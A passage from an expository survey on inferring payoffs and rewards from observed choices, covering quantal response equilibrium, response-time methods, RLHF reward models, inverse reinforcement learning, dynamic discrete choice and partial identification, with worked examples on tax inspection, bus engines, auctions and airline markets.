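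Experiments support QRE on this point. In *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) had 100 participants in Vienna each play 200 rounds of matching pennies, a game with the same conflict of interest as the tax game. They varied one reward for each player from round to round. In a Nash equilibrium, changing a player's own reward affects only the opponent's behaviour. In the experiment, players chose an action significantly more often when their own reward for it rose. Even the simplest logit QRE fitted the choices substantially better than Nash equilibrium.

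To estimate a QRE, an observer can solve the game for each candidate set of payoffs and keep the set that predicts the data best. A quicker method has two steps. The observer first records the frequencies of play, as in the equilibrium approach, and then uses them to fit the logit formula to one player at a time. The calculation of F above was the second step, with 25% as the frequency of inspections. If the game has several equilibria, the recorded frequencies already reflect the one the players are in. However, errors in the estimated frequencies carry over to the payoffs, which can matter a lot in small samples.

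The noise in a QRE can represent private information instead of mistakes. If each player privately knows their own ε and maximises their expected payoff plus ε, the same equations describe a Nash equilibrium of a game with private information. A taxpayer who evades one year in five may be making a mistake that year, or may have a reason the observer can't see, such as a sudden need for cash. The equations can't distinguish these explanations, although someone trying to help the taxpayer would want to know which was true.

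### How mistakes can help the observer

An agent's mistakes make some inferences easier. If the agent always takes the best action, the observer learns which action is best, but not by how much. If the agent sometimes takes other actions, the observer can estimate how much worse each one is from how often the agent takes it.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, use this to learn payoffs in games where a leader announces a strategy, possibly a random one, and a follower responds. In one of their examples the follower gets 0.9 from one action and 1 from another, whatever the leader does. A perfectly rational follower never takes the first action, so its payoff would stay hidden. But the leader has a lot riding on it:

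| Leader's payoff | Follower takes the worse action | Follower takes the better action |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's action 1 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Leader's action 2 | −99 | 1.1 |

The leader should take action 2 if the follower always chooses its better action. But if the follower uses logit choice with λ = 7.6, a value that earlier researchers estimated from human experiments, it takes the worse action about 32% of the time. The leader then loses about 31 on average by taking action 2 and earns about 32 by taking action 1.

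Wu and colleagues prove that if a leader has m actions and can see the follower's exact response frequencies, the leader can recover the follower's payoffs by trying m well-chosen strategies, however many actions the follower has. The frequencies under each strategy give the log-odds between every pair of the follower's actions, which is just enough information. For example, an inspector who either visits or doesn't would need to try only two inspection rates, even if the taxpayer had a hundred ways to evade. The method cannot recover a constant added to all the follower's payoffs for a given leader action, but such constants don't affect what the follower does.

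In practice, a leader sees single actions rather than how often the follower chooses each one. The number of observations the leader needs then grows roughly in proportion to the number of payoffs to learn, and halving the error takes about four times as many observations. Earlier methods that assumed the follower always best-responds could need exponentially many observations in the worst case.

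These guarantees assume that λ is known. Wu and colleagues cite experimental estimates ranging from 4 to 16, for payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An observer who uses 16 for a follower whose λ is 4 will estimate every payoff difference at a quarter of its true size. Noise also stops being useful at the extremes, because an agent who almost never errs makes few mistakes to learn from, and one who chooses at random reveals nothing about its payoffs.

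### Noise that can fit any behaviour

Everything so far relies on the exact shape of the noise. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that without strong restrictions on the noise, QRE can fit any behaviour in any normal-form game (one that can be written as a table of simultaneous choices), as long as every action occurs sometimes. This holds even if the noise must average zero and be independent across actions.

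The tax example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose that being caught is very bad for the taxpayer, with F = 100, so evading is worth −24.25 on average. Let the noise on evading be +30 with probability 0.2 and −7.5 with probability 0.8, which averages zero, and ignore the noise on complying. The taxpayer evades only when the noise is +30, which is 20% of the time. Now suppose that being caught doesn't matter to the taxpayer, with F = 0. Evading is then worth 0.75 on average, but noise of +4 with probability 0.2 and −1 with probability 0.8 again produces evasion 20% of the time. We can find noise that produces this rate for any F, and the same method works for the inspector.

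A reader may object that evading is noisier than complying in these examples. Haile and colleagues have a second construction in which every action's noise has the same distribution but the draws are related. For F = 100, the noise on complying is spread evenly between about −15.6 and 15.6. The noise on evading is 25 higher, wrapping round to the bottom of the range whenever it would pass the top. Both actions then have the same spread of noise, but a fifth of the time evading gets a bonus of 25 over complying, and otherwise a penalty of 6.25, so the evasion rate is again 20%.

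So if this is all we assume about the noise, we can learn nothing about payoffs from observing a single game, however many times. Logit choice avoids this problem because it assumes that the noise is independent and identically distributed, with a particular shape. Identifying F then depends largely on those assumptions.

Experimenters had often taken QRE's close fit to laboratory behaviour as strong support. Without rejecting QRE, Haile and colleagues point out that a good fit in one game is informative only if the assumptions about noise rule out a lot of other behaviour. They also note that researchers typically estimate a new λ for each version of a game. A single noise distribution did work across versions of the traveller's dilemma, but Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across different games, and other researchers found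 that the best-fitting noise changed as players gained experience. This instability is a serious problem for counterfactuals, because a forecast of evasion under a new fine has to use the λ estimated from behaviour under the old one.

### Weaker restrictions and tests across games

Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Palfrey replied in 2005 with regular QRE, which restricts choice probabilities directly instead of specifying the noise. It requires that every action have some chance of being chosen and that the probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs. If one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, its probability must rise. Within a game, players must choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often than those with lower ones.

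For the taxpayer, the last condition gives only a range for F. Evasion happens less than half the time, so it must be worse than complying, which means F must be greater than 3. This range includes the logit answers for every finite λ. It excludes the explanation in which being caught costs nothing, but not the one with F = 100. The range can also be wrong, because people who comply out of habit may evade less than half the time even if F is below 3.

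Other researchers compare behaviour across games. They assume invariance, meaning that the noise distribution stays the same when payoffs change. With two actions, under QRE, a player then never chooses an action less often when its expected advantage over the other has increased. With more actions, the corresponding requirement is cyclic monotonicity. For two games, this means that if we multiply each action's change in expected payoff by its change in probability and add up the results, the total can't be negative. Longer cycles of games give further inequalities, much as longer cycles of purchases do for a shopper.

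Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, turned these inequalities into a statistical test that works for noise of any shape. They had 96 students each play two or four different card-matching games with three actions per player. When they pooled all the students' choices, the test rejected QRE, with a statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 30.0. All the violations came from the row players, whose own payoffs differed between the games.

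When the 96 students were tested separately, only 29 made choices that contradicted the theory at the 5% level. Pooling assumes that everyone has the same noise, so differences between people may explain the gap between the pooled and individual results. But each student played a game only 10 or 20 times, which makes it hard to reject the theory for any one student. On average, a student's choices violated about 42% of the inequalities, though most of these violations could have been due to chance. The individual tests also check only whether a student responds sensibly to given expectations about opponents, not whether the whole group is in equilibrium.

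Hoelzemann and colleagues went further and estimated both the noise and the utility of money without assuming the shape of either. Their method holds one player's rewards fixed and changes the opponent's, so that the opponent plays differently. Each percentage-point change in the opponent's play shifts the first player's expected advantage from an action by the same amount, so the first player's responses identify the noise distribution, up to a choice of zero and scale. If the distribution differs when the player's own rewards change, some part of QRE or the invariance assumption is wrong.

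In their Vienna data, the test rejected QRE for 70% of participants under the assumptions of logit choice and risk neutrality. Relaxing either assumption lowered the figure to about 50%, and relaxing both lowered it to 30%. The test rejects too often in samples of this size, so the true figure may be lower still, although a more flexible theory is always easier to satisfy. For the group as a whole, the data contradicted every version of QRE, but the versions with flexible noise achieved over 90% of the possible improvement on random guessing. QRE is therefore a good approximation to these choices but not an exact description.

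The estimated noise included more small errors and more very large ones than logit noise would, and fewer moderate ones. Participants also overvalued whichever action appeared at the top of the screen by about €3, or 6% of the maximum reward. An observer who assumed that errors average out to zero would mistake this bias for a preference.

### Response times

Another way to deal with unknown noise is to measure how long people take to decide. If they decide faster when the difference in utility is larger, their decision times contain information about the noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show how to use this information for choices between two options.

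An example in *Time Will Tell* shows how an observer without timing data can infer the wrong preference. Someone chooses between 1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. Their attitude to risk varies from day to day, and they take the safe option 60% of the time. But on the days when they prefer the gamble, they like it so much that its average utility across all days is slightly higher than the safe option's. An observer who assumes that the noise is symmetric, as in logit choice, will conclude that the person prefers the safe option.

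With timing data, the observer can check whether a preference for x over y holds at every possible deadline. Let p be the share of choices that go to x, and let Fₓ(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices made within time t. The choices reveal a preference for x if

p × Fₓ(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_y(t) for every t.

The criterion is met if, for every deadline, the person chooses x within it at least as often as y. Since quick choices come from large utility differences, x then beats y by any given margin at least as often as y beats x by that margin. The average utility of x must therefore be at least as high as y's, whatever the shape of the noise. In the gambling example, the fastest choices all go to the gamble but most choices overall go to the safe option, so the criterion doesn't let us infer a preference either way. We learn less than we might want, but we avoid the mistake.

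The criterion recovers every preference correctly when the noise is symmetric, so an observer who believes in logit choice can use it without missing any preferences. If the observer assumes symmetry, response times can also reveal preferences between options that the person never compared directly. A slow choice of z over x and a quick choice of z over y suggest that x is closer to z in value, and so better than y. The exact comparison uses a particular percentile of response times, which depends on how often the person chose z, rather than the average. The published version, *Time Will Tell* (2021), reports remarkable accuracy in using these methods for prediction.

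Psychologists have a more specific model of how timing and choice are related, the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it crosses a threshold. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that this model reduces to logit choice if the observer ignores response times. All these methods still assume that stronger preferences produce faster choices. That assumption has a lot of experimental support and, unlike an assumption about the shape of the noise, concerns something researchers can measure. But the methods would be hard to apply to tax returns, because nobody records how long a taxpayer spends on each entry.

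### Reward models trained on comparisons

AI developers use logit choice on a large scale to train chatbots. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The fitting formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is logit choice between two options, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. It assumes that one set of scores applies to everyone. Suppose that two thirds of people prefer answer A by 2 units and the rest prefer B by 5, all with λ = 1. A then wins about 59% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although B has the higher average utility (if we can compare units between people at all). Collecting more pairwise comparisons doesn't solve this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when people's tastes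 differ, pairwise choices can't identify how those tastes are distributed, and that researchers need rankings of at least three answers. Response times may help here too. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them as a signal of how strongly someone prefers an answer, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) combines them with the drift-diffusion model to estimate average utility. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) leaves open whether average utility is the right target or whether an alternative, such as separate scores for each group or person, would be better.

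## Inferring preferences from sequences of decisions

Unlike the taxpayer in the earlier examples, who makes one choice and receives a payoff, a bus company that puts off replacing an engine saves money this month but may pay more for repairs next year. An observer has to separate what an action is worth to the agent now from what the agent expects it to lead to. Economists took up this problem in the 1980s and AI researchers more than a decade later. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations. Rust founded much of the economists' work on the problem.

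### States, rewards and policies

Both fields use Markov decision processes. At each step the agent is in some state s, such as the mileage of an engine, and takes an action a. The action brings a reward r(s,a) for that step alone, and the transition probabilities determine how likely each next state s′ is. The agent cares about the total of all future rewards, but a reward t steps away counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

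With enough data, an observer can estimate the policy and the transition probabilities by counting. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring the rewards from these estimates. Researchers usually assume a value for the discount factor γ, although no single γ describes someone who gives extra weight to the present (a hyperbolic discounter).

Two totals are useful here. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted total of everything the agent will receive from that state onwards. The value of an action in a state is

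Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)],

where E denotes the average over possible next states.

### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, considered an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q, and characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. If the observer knows the policy and the transitions, every Q is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so requiring that no other action has a higher Q gives a set of linear inequalities, as in inverse game theory.

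Degenerate solutions also occur with sequences of decisions. If every reward is the same, every policy is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention another solution, which gives a positive reward to whatever the agent does and zero to everything else. Under this solution, the explanation for a manager replacing worn engines is simply that the manager likes replacing them.

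A less obvious ambiguity is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Suppose each state has a bonus that is added, discounted, to the agent's reward when it arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Over a whole sequence of states these changes cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting state. The bonuses therefore can't change which policy is best, so an observer can't tell from the policy whether they exist.

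Of the rewards that could explain the observed policy, Ng and Russell chose those under which it beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That gives one answer, but there is no particular reason to think the agent's real rewards have this property.

For some purposes the true rewards aren't needed. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a machine to perform a task as well as an expert. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. If the machine's expected discounted total of each feature matches the expert's, its expected discounted reward must also match, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm gets close to the expert's performance, though it may not recover the expert's rewards.

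### Why logit choice leaves rewards ambiguous

The logit rule from the previous section also works for agents who look ahead, with Q in place of the payoff. Choices reveal only precision times payoff, so we can choose the unit of reward to make the precision 1. Then

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b. If the noise averages zero, the value of being in the state, including the benefit of choosing after seeing the noise, is the logarithm of that sum:

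V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s,b)).

Taking the logarithm of the first equation therefore gives

ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

and replacing Q by its definition gives

r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side of the last equation except V. Cao and colleagues prove that every choice of V gives rewards that produce the observed policy. If we assign an arbitrary number V(s) to each state and use that equation to define the rewards, then Q(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s). Because the probabilities in each state add up to one, ln Σ exp(Q(s,b)) equals V(s), so the arbitrary numbers are the values of the states under these rewards. Logit choice then reproduces the observed policy exactly.

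Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the choice frequencies in each state must add up to one, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n degrees of freedom undetermined, one for each state. One of these is harmless, because adding a constant to V adds a constant to every reward, but the other n − 1 can matter a great deal.

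### An engine with two states

Suppose an engine is either good or worn. Running it for a month leaves it worn, and replacing it provides a good engine next month. The manager replaces good engines 10% of the time and worn ones 50% of the time, and γ is 0.9. Set the reward for running a worn engine to zero, and let D be the value of having a good engine rather than a worn one, V(good) − V(worn). The formula gives these rewards:

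- running a good engine: D + 0.59
- replacing a good engine: 0.1D − 1.61
- running a worn engine: 0
- replacing a worn engine: −0.9D

Every value of D fits the manager's behaviour perfectly, so the observer needs another assumption to choose one. The last column below shows what each assumption predicts if a new lubricant stops good engines from wearing out.

| Assumption | Run good | Replace good | Run worn | Replace worn | Worn engines replaced after the change |
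|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running pays the same in both states (D = −0.59) | 0 | −1.67 | 0 | 0.53 | 28% |
| Both states are equally valuable (D = 0) | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Replacing costs the same in both states (D = 1.61) | 2.20 | −1.45 | 0 | −1.45 | 85% |

The last row is the most consistent with common sense. A good engine that lasts is worth more, so the manager replaces more of the worn ones. In the first row, the manager gains nothing from a good engine but enjoys replacing worn ones, and an engine that never wears out would end that enjoyment.

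Other predictions don't depend on D. Suppose there is no lubricant, but the manager receives a subsidy worth one unit for each replacement. The predicted replacement rate for worn engines then rises from 50% to 67% in all three rows. The rows differ only by bonuses for arriving in a state and matching payments for leaving it, and these still cancel when the subsidy is added. They no longer cancel with the lubricant, because it changes where the actions lead and the observer calculated each action's average bonus using the old transitions. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues on which counterfactual predictions are unaffected by such differences.

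### Dynamic discrete choice

The example is a simplified version of Rust's 1987 study of a manager who decided when to replace bus engines. Rust extended McFadden's random utility model to sequences of decisions, which economists call dynamic discrete choice. The manager always makes the best decision given what he knows, but his choices look random to the observer because he sees things that are missing from the records, such as how an engine sounds.

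Rust gave the rewards a simple form. In the standard version of the problem, the maintenance cost rises in proportion to mileage and replacement has a fixed cost, which leaves only two numbers to estimate. A computer tries a pair of costs, solves for the value of every state, calculates how probable the recorded decisions would be, and adjusts the costs to make those decisions more probable. This is slow when there are many states, because the computer has to solve the whole decision problem again for each pair.

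In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to avoid most of that work. Under logit choice, the log-odds of two actions equal the difference between their Q values. In the two-state example, the manager runs a good engine nine times as often as he replaces it, so running must be better by ln 9, or about 2.20, with future rewards included. An economist can therefore estimate the policy first, by counting, and use it to work out what the future is worth to the agent. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the computer needs to calculate the expected future total of each feature only once. As in the two-step method for quantal response equilibrium, however, errors in the counted frequencies carry over to the estimated rewards. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira later reduced this problem by repeating the two steps, using the estimated rewards to improve the estimated policy.

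Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that choices don't identify the rewards, even if the economist knows the discount factor, the transitions and the distribution of the noise. Also knowing the reward for one action in every state is enough to identify the rest. Researchers now call this an anchor action, and often set its reward to zero. The first row of the table set the reward for running the engine to zero, which went wrong because this is a normalisation of the harmful kind described earlier.

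Economists also usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs about the transitions are correct. When the rewards are obvious, they can sometimes drop this assumption and estimate beliefs instead. Axel Anderson and colleagues did this for professional tennis players by assuming that a server wants only to win the game.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

AI researchers reached the logit formula by a different argument. Abbeel and Ng had tried to match the expert's feature totals, but many policies can do that. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random of these policies, as measured by entropy, because it assumes the least beyond the data. They applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. According to Rawat and Rust, it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in data held back for testing.

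The algorithm starts with a guess at the weight of each feature. It solves for the logit policy, calculates the feature totals that this policy would produce, and compares them with the drivers' actual totals. If the drivers spend more time on motorways than the policy predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways. The weights that make the totals match also make the observed choices most probable, so they are the economists' maximum likelihood estimates.

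When outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 version made agents look too fond of risk because it measured the randomness of whole journeys, including the part due to luck. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by measuring only the randomness in the agent's own choices. With that correction and a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the method is nearly identical to dynamic discrete choice with logit noise.

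The two fields still interpret the randomness differently. Economists attribute it to information that the agent has but the observer lacks. In maximum-entropy IRL, the agent behaves as if it valued randomness for its own sake, and Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason for an agent to value it.

### What each field wants the estimates for

Economists infer rewards mainly to predict the effects of new policies. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences for cars using data from a period when the tax on new cars was very high and had hardly varied. They calculated that a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Extrapolating past behaviour would have helped little, because there had been no similar tax cuts. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement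 Learning* (2022) makes the same point about a Tobin tax on financial trades, whose effects depend on why investors trade.

AI researchers usually want a machine that performs well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes economics as an "inference culture" and reinforcement learning as a "control culture". In one of the largest applications of IRL, Matt Barnes and colleagues inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the estimated rewards are the travellers' true ones, as long as the recommended routes are good.

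Separating the reward from the shaping bonuses starts to matter when the machine's circumstances change. Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot by imitation, and it failed completely when they disabled two of its legs. When they instead used a method that tries to make this separation, a robot trained on the resulting reward learned to crawl in a new way. But their proof that the method recovers the true reward applies only if transitions are deterministic and the reward depends on the state alone, not on the action. Few economic problems meet either condition. Actions such as replacing an engine, for example, usually have costs of their own, which makes the reward depend on the action.

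### Recent work that combines the two

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) combines the economists' anchor action with the neural networks common in AI. Its method, GLADIUS, trains a network to estimate Q. It penalises the network for giving the observed actions a low probability, and for giving the anchor action a value that differs from the known reward plus the discounted future value. Subtracting the discounted future value from Q then gives the rewards for the other actions. The researcher doesn't need to specify a formula for the rewards. Nor does the researcher need to estimate the transition probabilities, which is very hard when there are many states.

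Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on simulated bus engines with 20 levels of mileage. With 1,000 buses, its estimated rewards were off by 0.52% on average. Rust's original method was off by 0.71%, even though it had the true transitions and the correct formula for the rewards. Two methods designed for imitation had errors of 72% and 113%. Adding 100 irrelevant variables to the state made the problem far too large for Rust's method and raised the error of GLADIUS to about 11%.

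The narrow win over Rust's method is less impressive than it looks because the average error gives most weight to common situations, and the simulated manager rarely let an engine get past a mileage of 5. At a mileage of 10, which didn't occur in the data, the true reward for running the engine was −10. GLADIUS estimated it at −9.36 and Rust's method at −10.12. A counterfactual in which managers keep engines for longer would depend on high-mileage states that were rarely or never visited, where knowing the right formula is an advantage. The simulated manager followed the logit model exactly, so the test shows that GLADIUS can estimate the model's rewards but doesn't show whether the model describes real managers.

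Whether an anchor is believable depends on the setting. Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang (2026) studied people who read serial fiction one episode at a time, and used Fu's method with the text of each episode as part of the state. Their anchor is that a reader who quits the story gets nothing more from it, which is easier to accept than assuming that running a worn engine is free. They estimate that making weak episodes free can increase later purchases by readers who are willing to pay a lot, because it keeps them reading until the story improves.

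There is some evidence that such models make accurate predictions. Rawat and Rust report that Lee and colleagues, and earlier Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, each fitted a model to the control group in a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. This is encouraging because a model can fit the control group's behaviour and still mispredict the treatment group's.

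### Firms that look ahead and compete

When several firms look ahead, each firm's future profits depend on what the others will do in every state. Solving such a game is very slow, and it may have many equilibria. Patrick Bajari, Lanier Benkard and Jonathan Levin avoid solving it in *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition* (2007). In the first step, like Hotz and Miller, they estimate the firms' policies and the transitions between states from the data. They then simulate the industry many times to find what a firm can expect to earn if every firm follows the observed policies, and what it could expect if it alone deviated. In the second step, they look for payoffs under which the observed policy is at least as profitable as each alternative.

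Suppose the simulations show that a firm's observed policy earns a discounted total of 100 before investment costs and involves two expansions. Never expanding would earn 80, and a policy with three expansions would earn 106. Let c be the cost of an expansion, and ignore the discounting of costs. Since the firm chose its policy over never expanding, 100 − 2c is at least 80, so c is at most 10. Since it also chose its policy over the one with three expansions, 100 − 2c is at least 106 − 3c, so c is at least 6. Comparing more alternatives can narrow the range. The computer has to run the simulations only once, because they don't depend on c.

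Researchers can use the method without knowing how the firms settled on their equilibrium, but they normally assume that the firms play the same one throughout the data. If half the markets were in one equilibrium and half in another, the estimated policy would be an average that no firm follows.

Computer scientists have since made the search for payoffs faster. In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) treat it as a contest between two imaginary players. The first chooses payoffs to make the observed behaviour look like an equilibrium, and the second looks for each agent's most profitable deviation. The first player tries to minimise the total gain from these deviations, which is the suboptimality loss described earlier. They prove that for a large class of games, including those with finitely many states and actions, standard algorithms find suitable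 payoffs in polynomial time. For games that unfold over time, a simulator can supply the estimates the algorithm needs.

They also extended the method to cases where the observer sees only a summary of the agents' actions, such as market prices. On data from Spanish electricity markets, it predicted prices better than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. However, a price forecast can be accurate even if the inferred payoffs it is based on are wrong.

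### Why rewards learned from one equilibrium may not transfer

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) illustrates the problem with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by catching a stag together but can also hunt hares. An observer sees both of them hunt stag. The table shows one hunter's payoffs in the real game and in another game that fits the same behaviour. The other hunter's payoffs are symmetrical.

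| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Real game: hunt stag | 3 | 0 |
| Real game: hunt hare | 0 | 1 |
| Inferred game: hunt stag | 2 | 0 |
| Inferred game: hunt hare | 0 | −1 |

In the real game, a hunter whose partner hunts hare should do the same, so both hunting hare is a second equilibrium. In the inferred game, stag is always the better choice. The observed behaviour shows only that stag is at least as good as hare when the partner hunts stag. It doesn't constrain the payoffs in the right-hand column, where the partner hunts hare. An observer who used the inferred game to predict what happens after trust breaks down would expect the hunters to go straight back to hunting stag.

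Logit choice helps, because hunters who sometimes hunt hares reveal something about the right-hand column. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example the first hunter has a precision of 0.5 and hunts stag 78% of the time, while the second has a precision of 1 and does so 89% of the time. The first hunter's log-odds, divided by the precision, show that stag is better by about 2.6 on average, given how the partner behaves. Let x be the advantage of stag when the partner hunts stag, and y the advantage of hare when the partner hunts hare. Then

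0.89x − 0.11y ≈ 2.6.

The true values, x = 3 and y = 1, fit this equation, but so do x = 2.9 and y = 0, or x = 4 and y = 9. These pairs imply very different behaviour if the partner starts hunting hares more often. If the observer knows both hunters' precisions and knows that the game is symmetrical, the second hunter's choices supply a second equation, and the two equations together give the true values.

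Without such knowledge, we can infer from logit play only the average reward from each action, given what the others currently do. This seriously limits counterfactuals, since new rules usually change what the others do. Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on logit play to rule out multiple equilibria, but this works only when the precisions are low enough. If both hunters had a precision of 5, the real game would again have one equilibrium in which they mostly hunt stag and another in which they mostly hunt hares.

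Freihaut and Ramponi show that the rewards can be identified up to a constant under stronger assumptions. One player's gain must be the other's loss, and each reward must be the sum of a part that depends on one player's action and a part that depends on the other's. The second assumption rules out the stag hunt, where the benefit of hunting stag depends on whether the partner does too.

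## Assuming less and accepting a range of answers

The methods so far mostly reach a single answer by making assumptions about behaviour that the observer usually can't check, such as equilibrium play, logit noise or an anchor action. The economists Charles Manski and Elie Tamer are associated with a more cautious approach. They start from assumptions that few people would dispute and report the whole identified set. Stronger assumptions narrow the set but make it less believable, so it helps to know how much of a precise answer comes from the assumptions rather than the data.

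In the tax example, we can drop both equilibrium and the logit formula. Suppose we assume only that the taxpayer loses at most 0.1 per tax return compared with a best response, where 1 is the gain from getting away with evasion. Compared with complying, evading is still worth 0.75 − 0.25F on average. If F is below 3, the best response is always to evade, and the taxpayer loses by complying 80% of the time:

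0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25F) ≤ 0.1, which gives F ≥ 2.5.

If F is above 3, the best response is always to comply, and the taxpayer loses by evading 20% of the time:

0.2 × (0.25F − 0.75) ≤ 0.1, which gives F ≤ 5.

The identified set therefore runs from 2.5 to 5. It contains the equilibrium answer of 3 and the logit answers for any precision above about 2.8. It extends further above 3 than below because the taxpayer rarely evades, so even if evading is a bad mistake, it lowers the taxpayer's average payoff only slightly.

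The width of the range depends on the tolerance, which the observer has to choose. Allowing a loss of 0.2 widens the range to between 2 and 7. The range can also exclude the true value of F. For example, a taxpayer whose F is really 19, but who wrongly believes that the inspection rate is 5%, loses 0.8 per return without knowing it.

### Bounds from ascending auctions

In the standard model of an ascending auction, the price rises smoothly while each bidder holds down a button, and losing bidders let go when the price reaches their value. Real bidders call out prices when they like, raise the price in jumps, and sometimes never bid because the price has already passed their limit. *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions* (Haile and Tamer, 2003) assumes only that bidders don't bid more than the good is worth to them and don't let a rival win at a price they would be willing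 to beat.

Suppose the highest bids of three bidders are 40, 70 and 100, and each new bid must exceed the last by at least 5. By the first assumption, the bidders' values are at least 40, 70 and 100. By the second, neither loser values the good at more than 105, or they would have bid again. The lowest bidder's value could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 105, a range too wide to be much use. But the observer usually wants to know how values are distributed across bidders, not each bidder's value, and can learn more about the distribution by combining many auctions.

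In any auction, the second-highest value is at least the second-highest bid and at most the winning bid plus the increment. Suppose that in auctions with three bidders, the second-highest bid is 60 or less in 65% of cases, and the winning bid plus the increment is 60 or less in 50%. The probability that the second-highest value is 60 or less is then between 50% and 65%. If values are independent draws from one distribution, and a share H of all bidders value the good at 60 or less, this probability equals 3H² − 2H³, so H lies between 50% and about 60%. The observer repeats this for every price, and also uses the lower bids wherever they give a tighter limit.

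If bidders behave as in the button model, the auction stops at the runner-up's value and the two limits coincide, so the weaker assumptions give as exact an answer as the stronger ones. Methods that rely on the button model can be badly wrong when bidders behave differently. Haile and Tamer simulated samples of 200 auctions with six bidders and a minimum increment of 5%, and tried an established method that treats every losing bid as the bidder's value. Even without jumps in the bidding, the true distribution lay outside the method's 90% confidence bands over most of its range.

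Haile and Tamer's assumptions can fail too. In an online auction with a fixed closing time, a bidder can win with a last-second bid that others were willing to beat. If bidders' values are correlated, the formula for H is wrong and the lower limit can exceed the upper one, in which case the observer at least knows there is a problem.

### Airline routes without a rule for selecting equilibria

As described earlier, an entry game with several equilibria gives only a range of probabilities for some outcomes. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, use such ranges to estimate what makes a route profitable for an airline. They assume that the airlines on each route are in equilibrium, but make no assumption about how they reach one equilibrium rather than another.

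For each candidate set of payoffs, a computer draws the unobserved part of profits many times and finds every equilibrium for each draw. An outcome's probability must be at least the share of draws in which it is the only equilibrium, and at most the share in which it is one of the equilibria. The method keeps the candidate if the observed frequency of every outcome lies between these limits. Economists call such conditions moment inequalities because they limit averages (moments) of the data.

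Take the two firms that each earn −1, 2 or 5 alone, with equal probability, but suppose the observer doesn't know d, the amount a rival's entry costs each firm. Both firms enter in 1/9 of towns, neither does in 1/9, only A does in 4/9, and only B does in 3/9. If d were below 2, both firms would enter whenever each could earn at least 2 alone, which happens in 4/9 of towns. If d were above 5, they would never both enter, as long as they don't randomise. So d must be between 2 and 5. Every value in between fits the data equally well, and observing more towns of the same kind would not narrow the range.

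Ciliberto and Tamer allowed each airline to affect its rivals differently. They found that the large airlines American, Delta and United affect their competitors' profits differently than Southwest and other low-cost carriers do. An airline's effect on its rivals also grows with its presence at the airports.

Ranges found in this way can be wider than necessary. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) points out that they may include payoffs that conflict with other implications of the same model. It develops a fast method for finding exactly the payoffs that fit the observations when players are in correlated equilibrium. The method also calculates the distance between the two most different sets of payoffs that fit, which shows how much the data leave undetermined.

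### Rational players who are not in equilibrium

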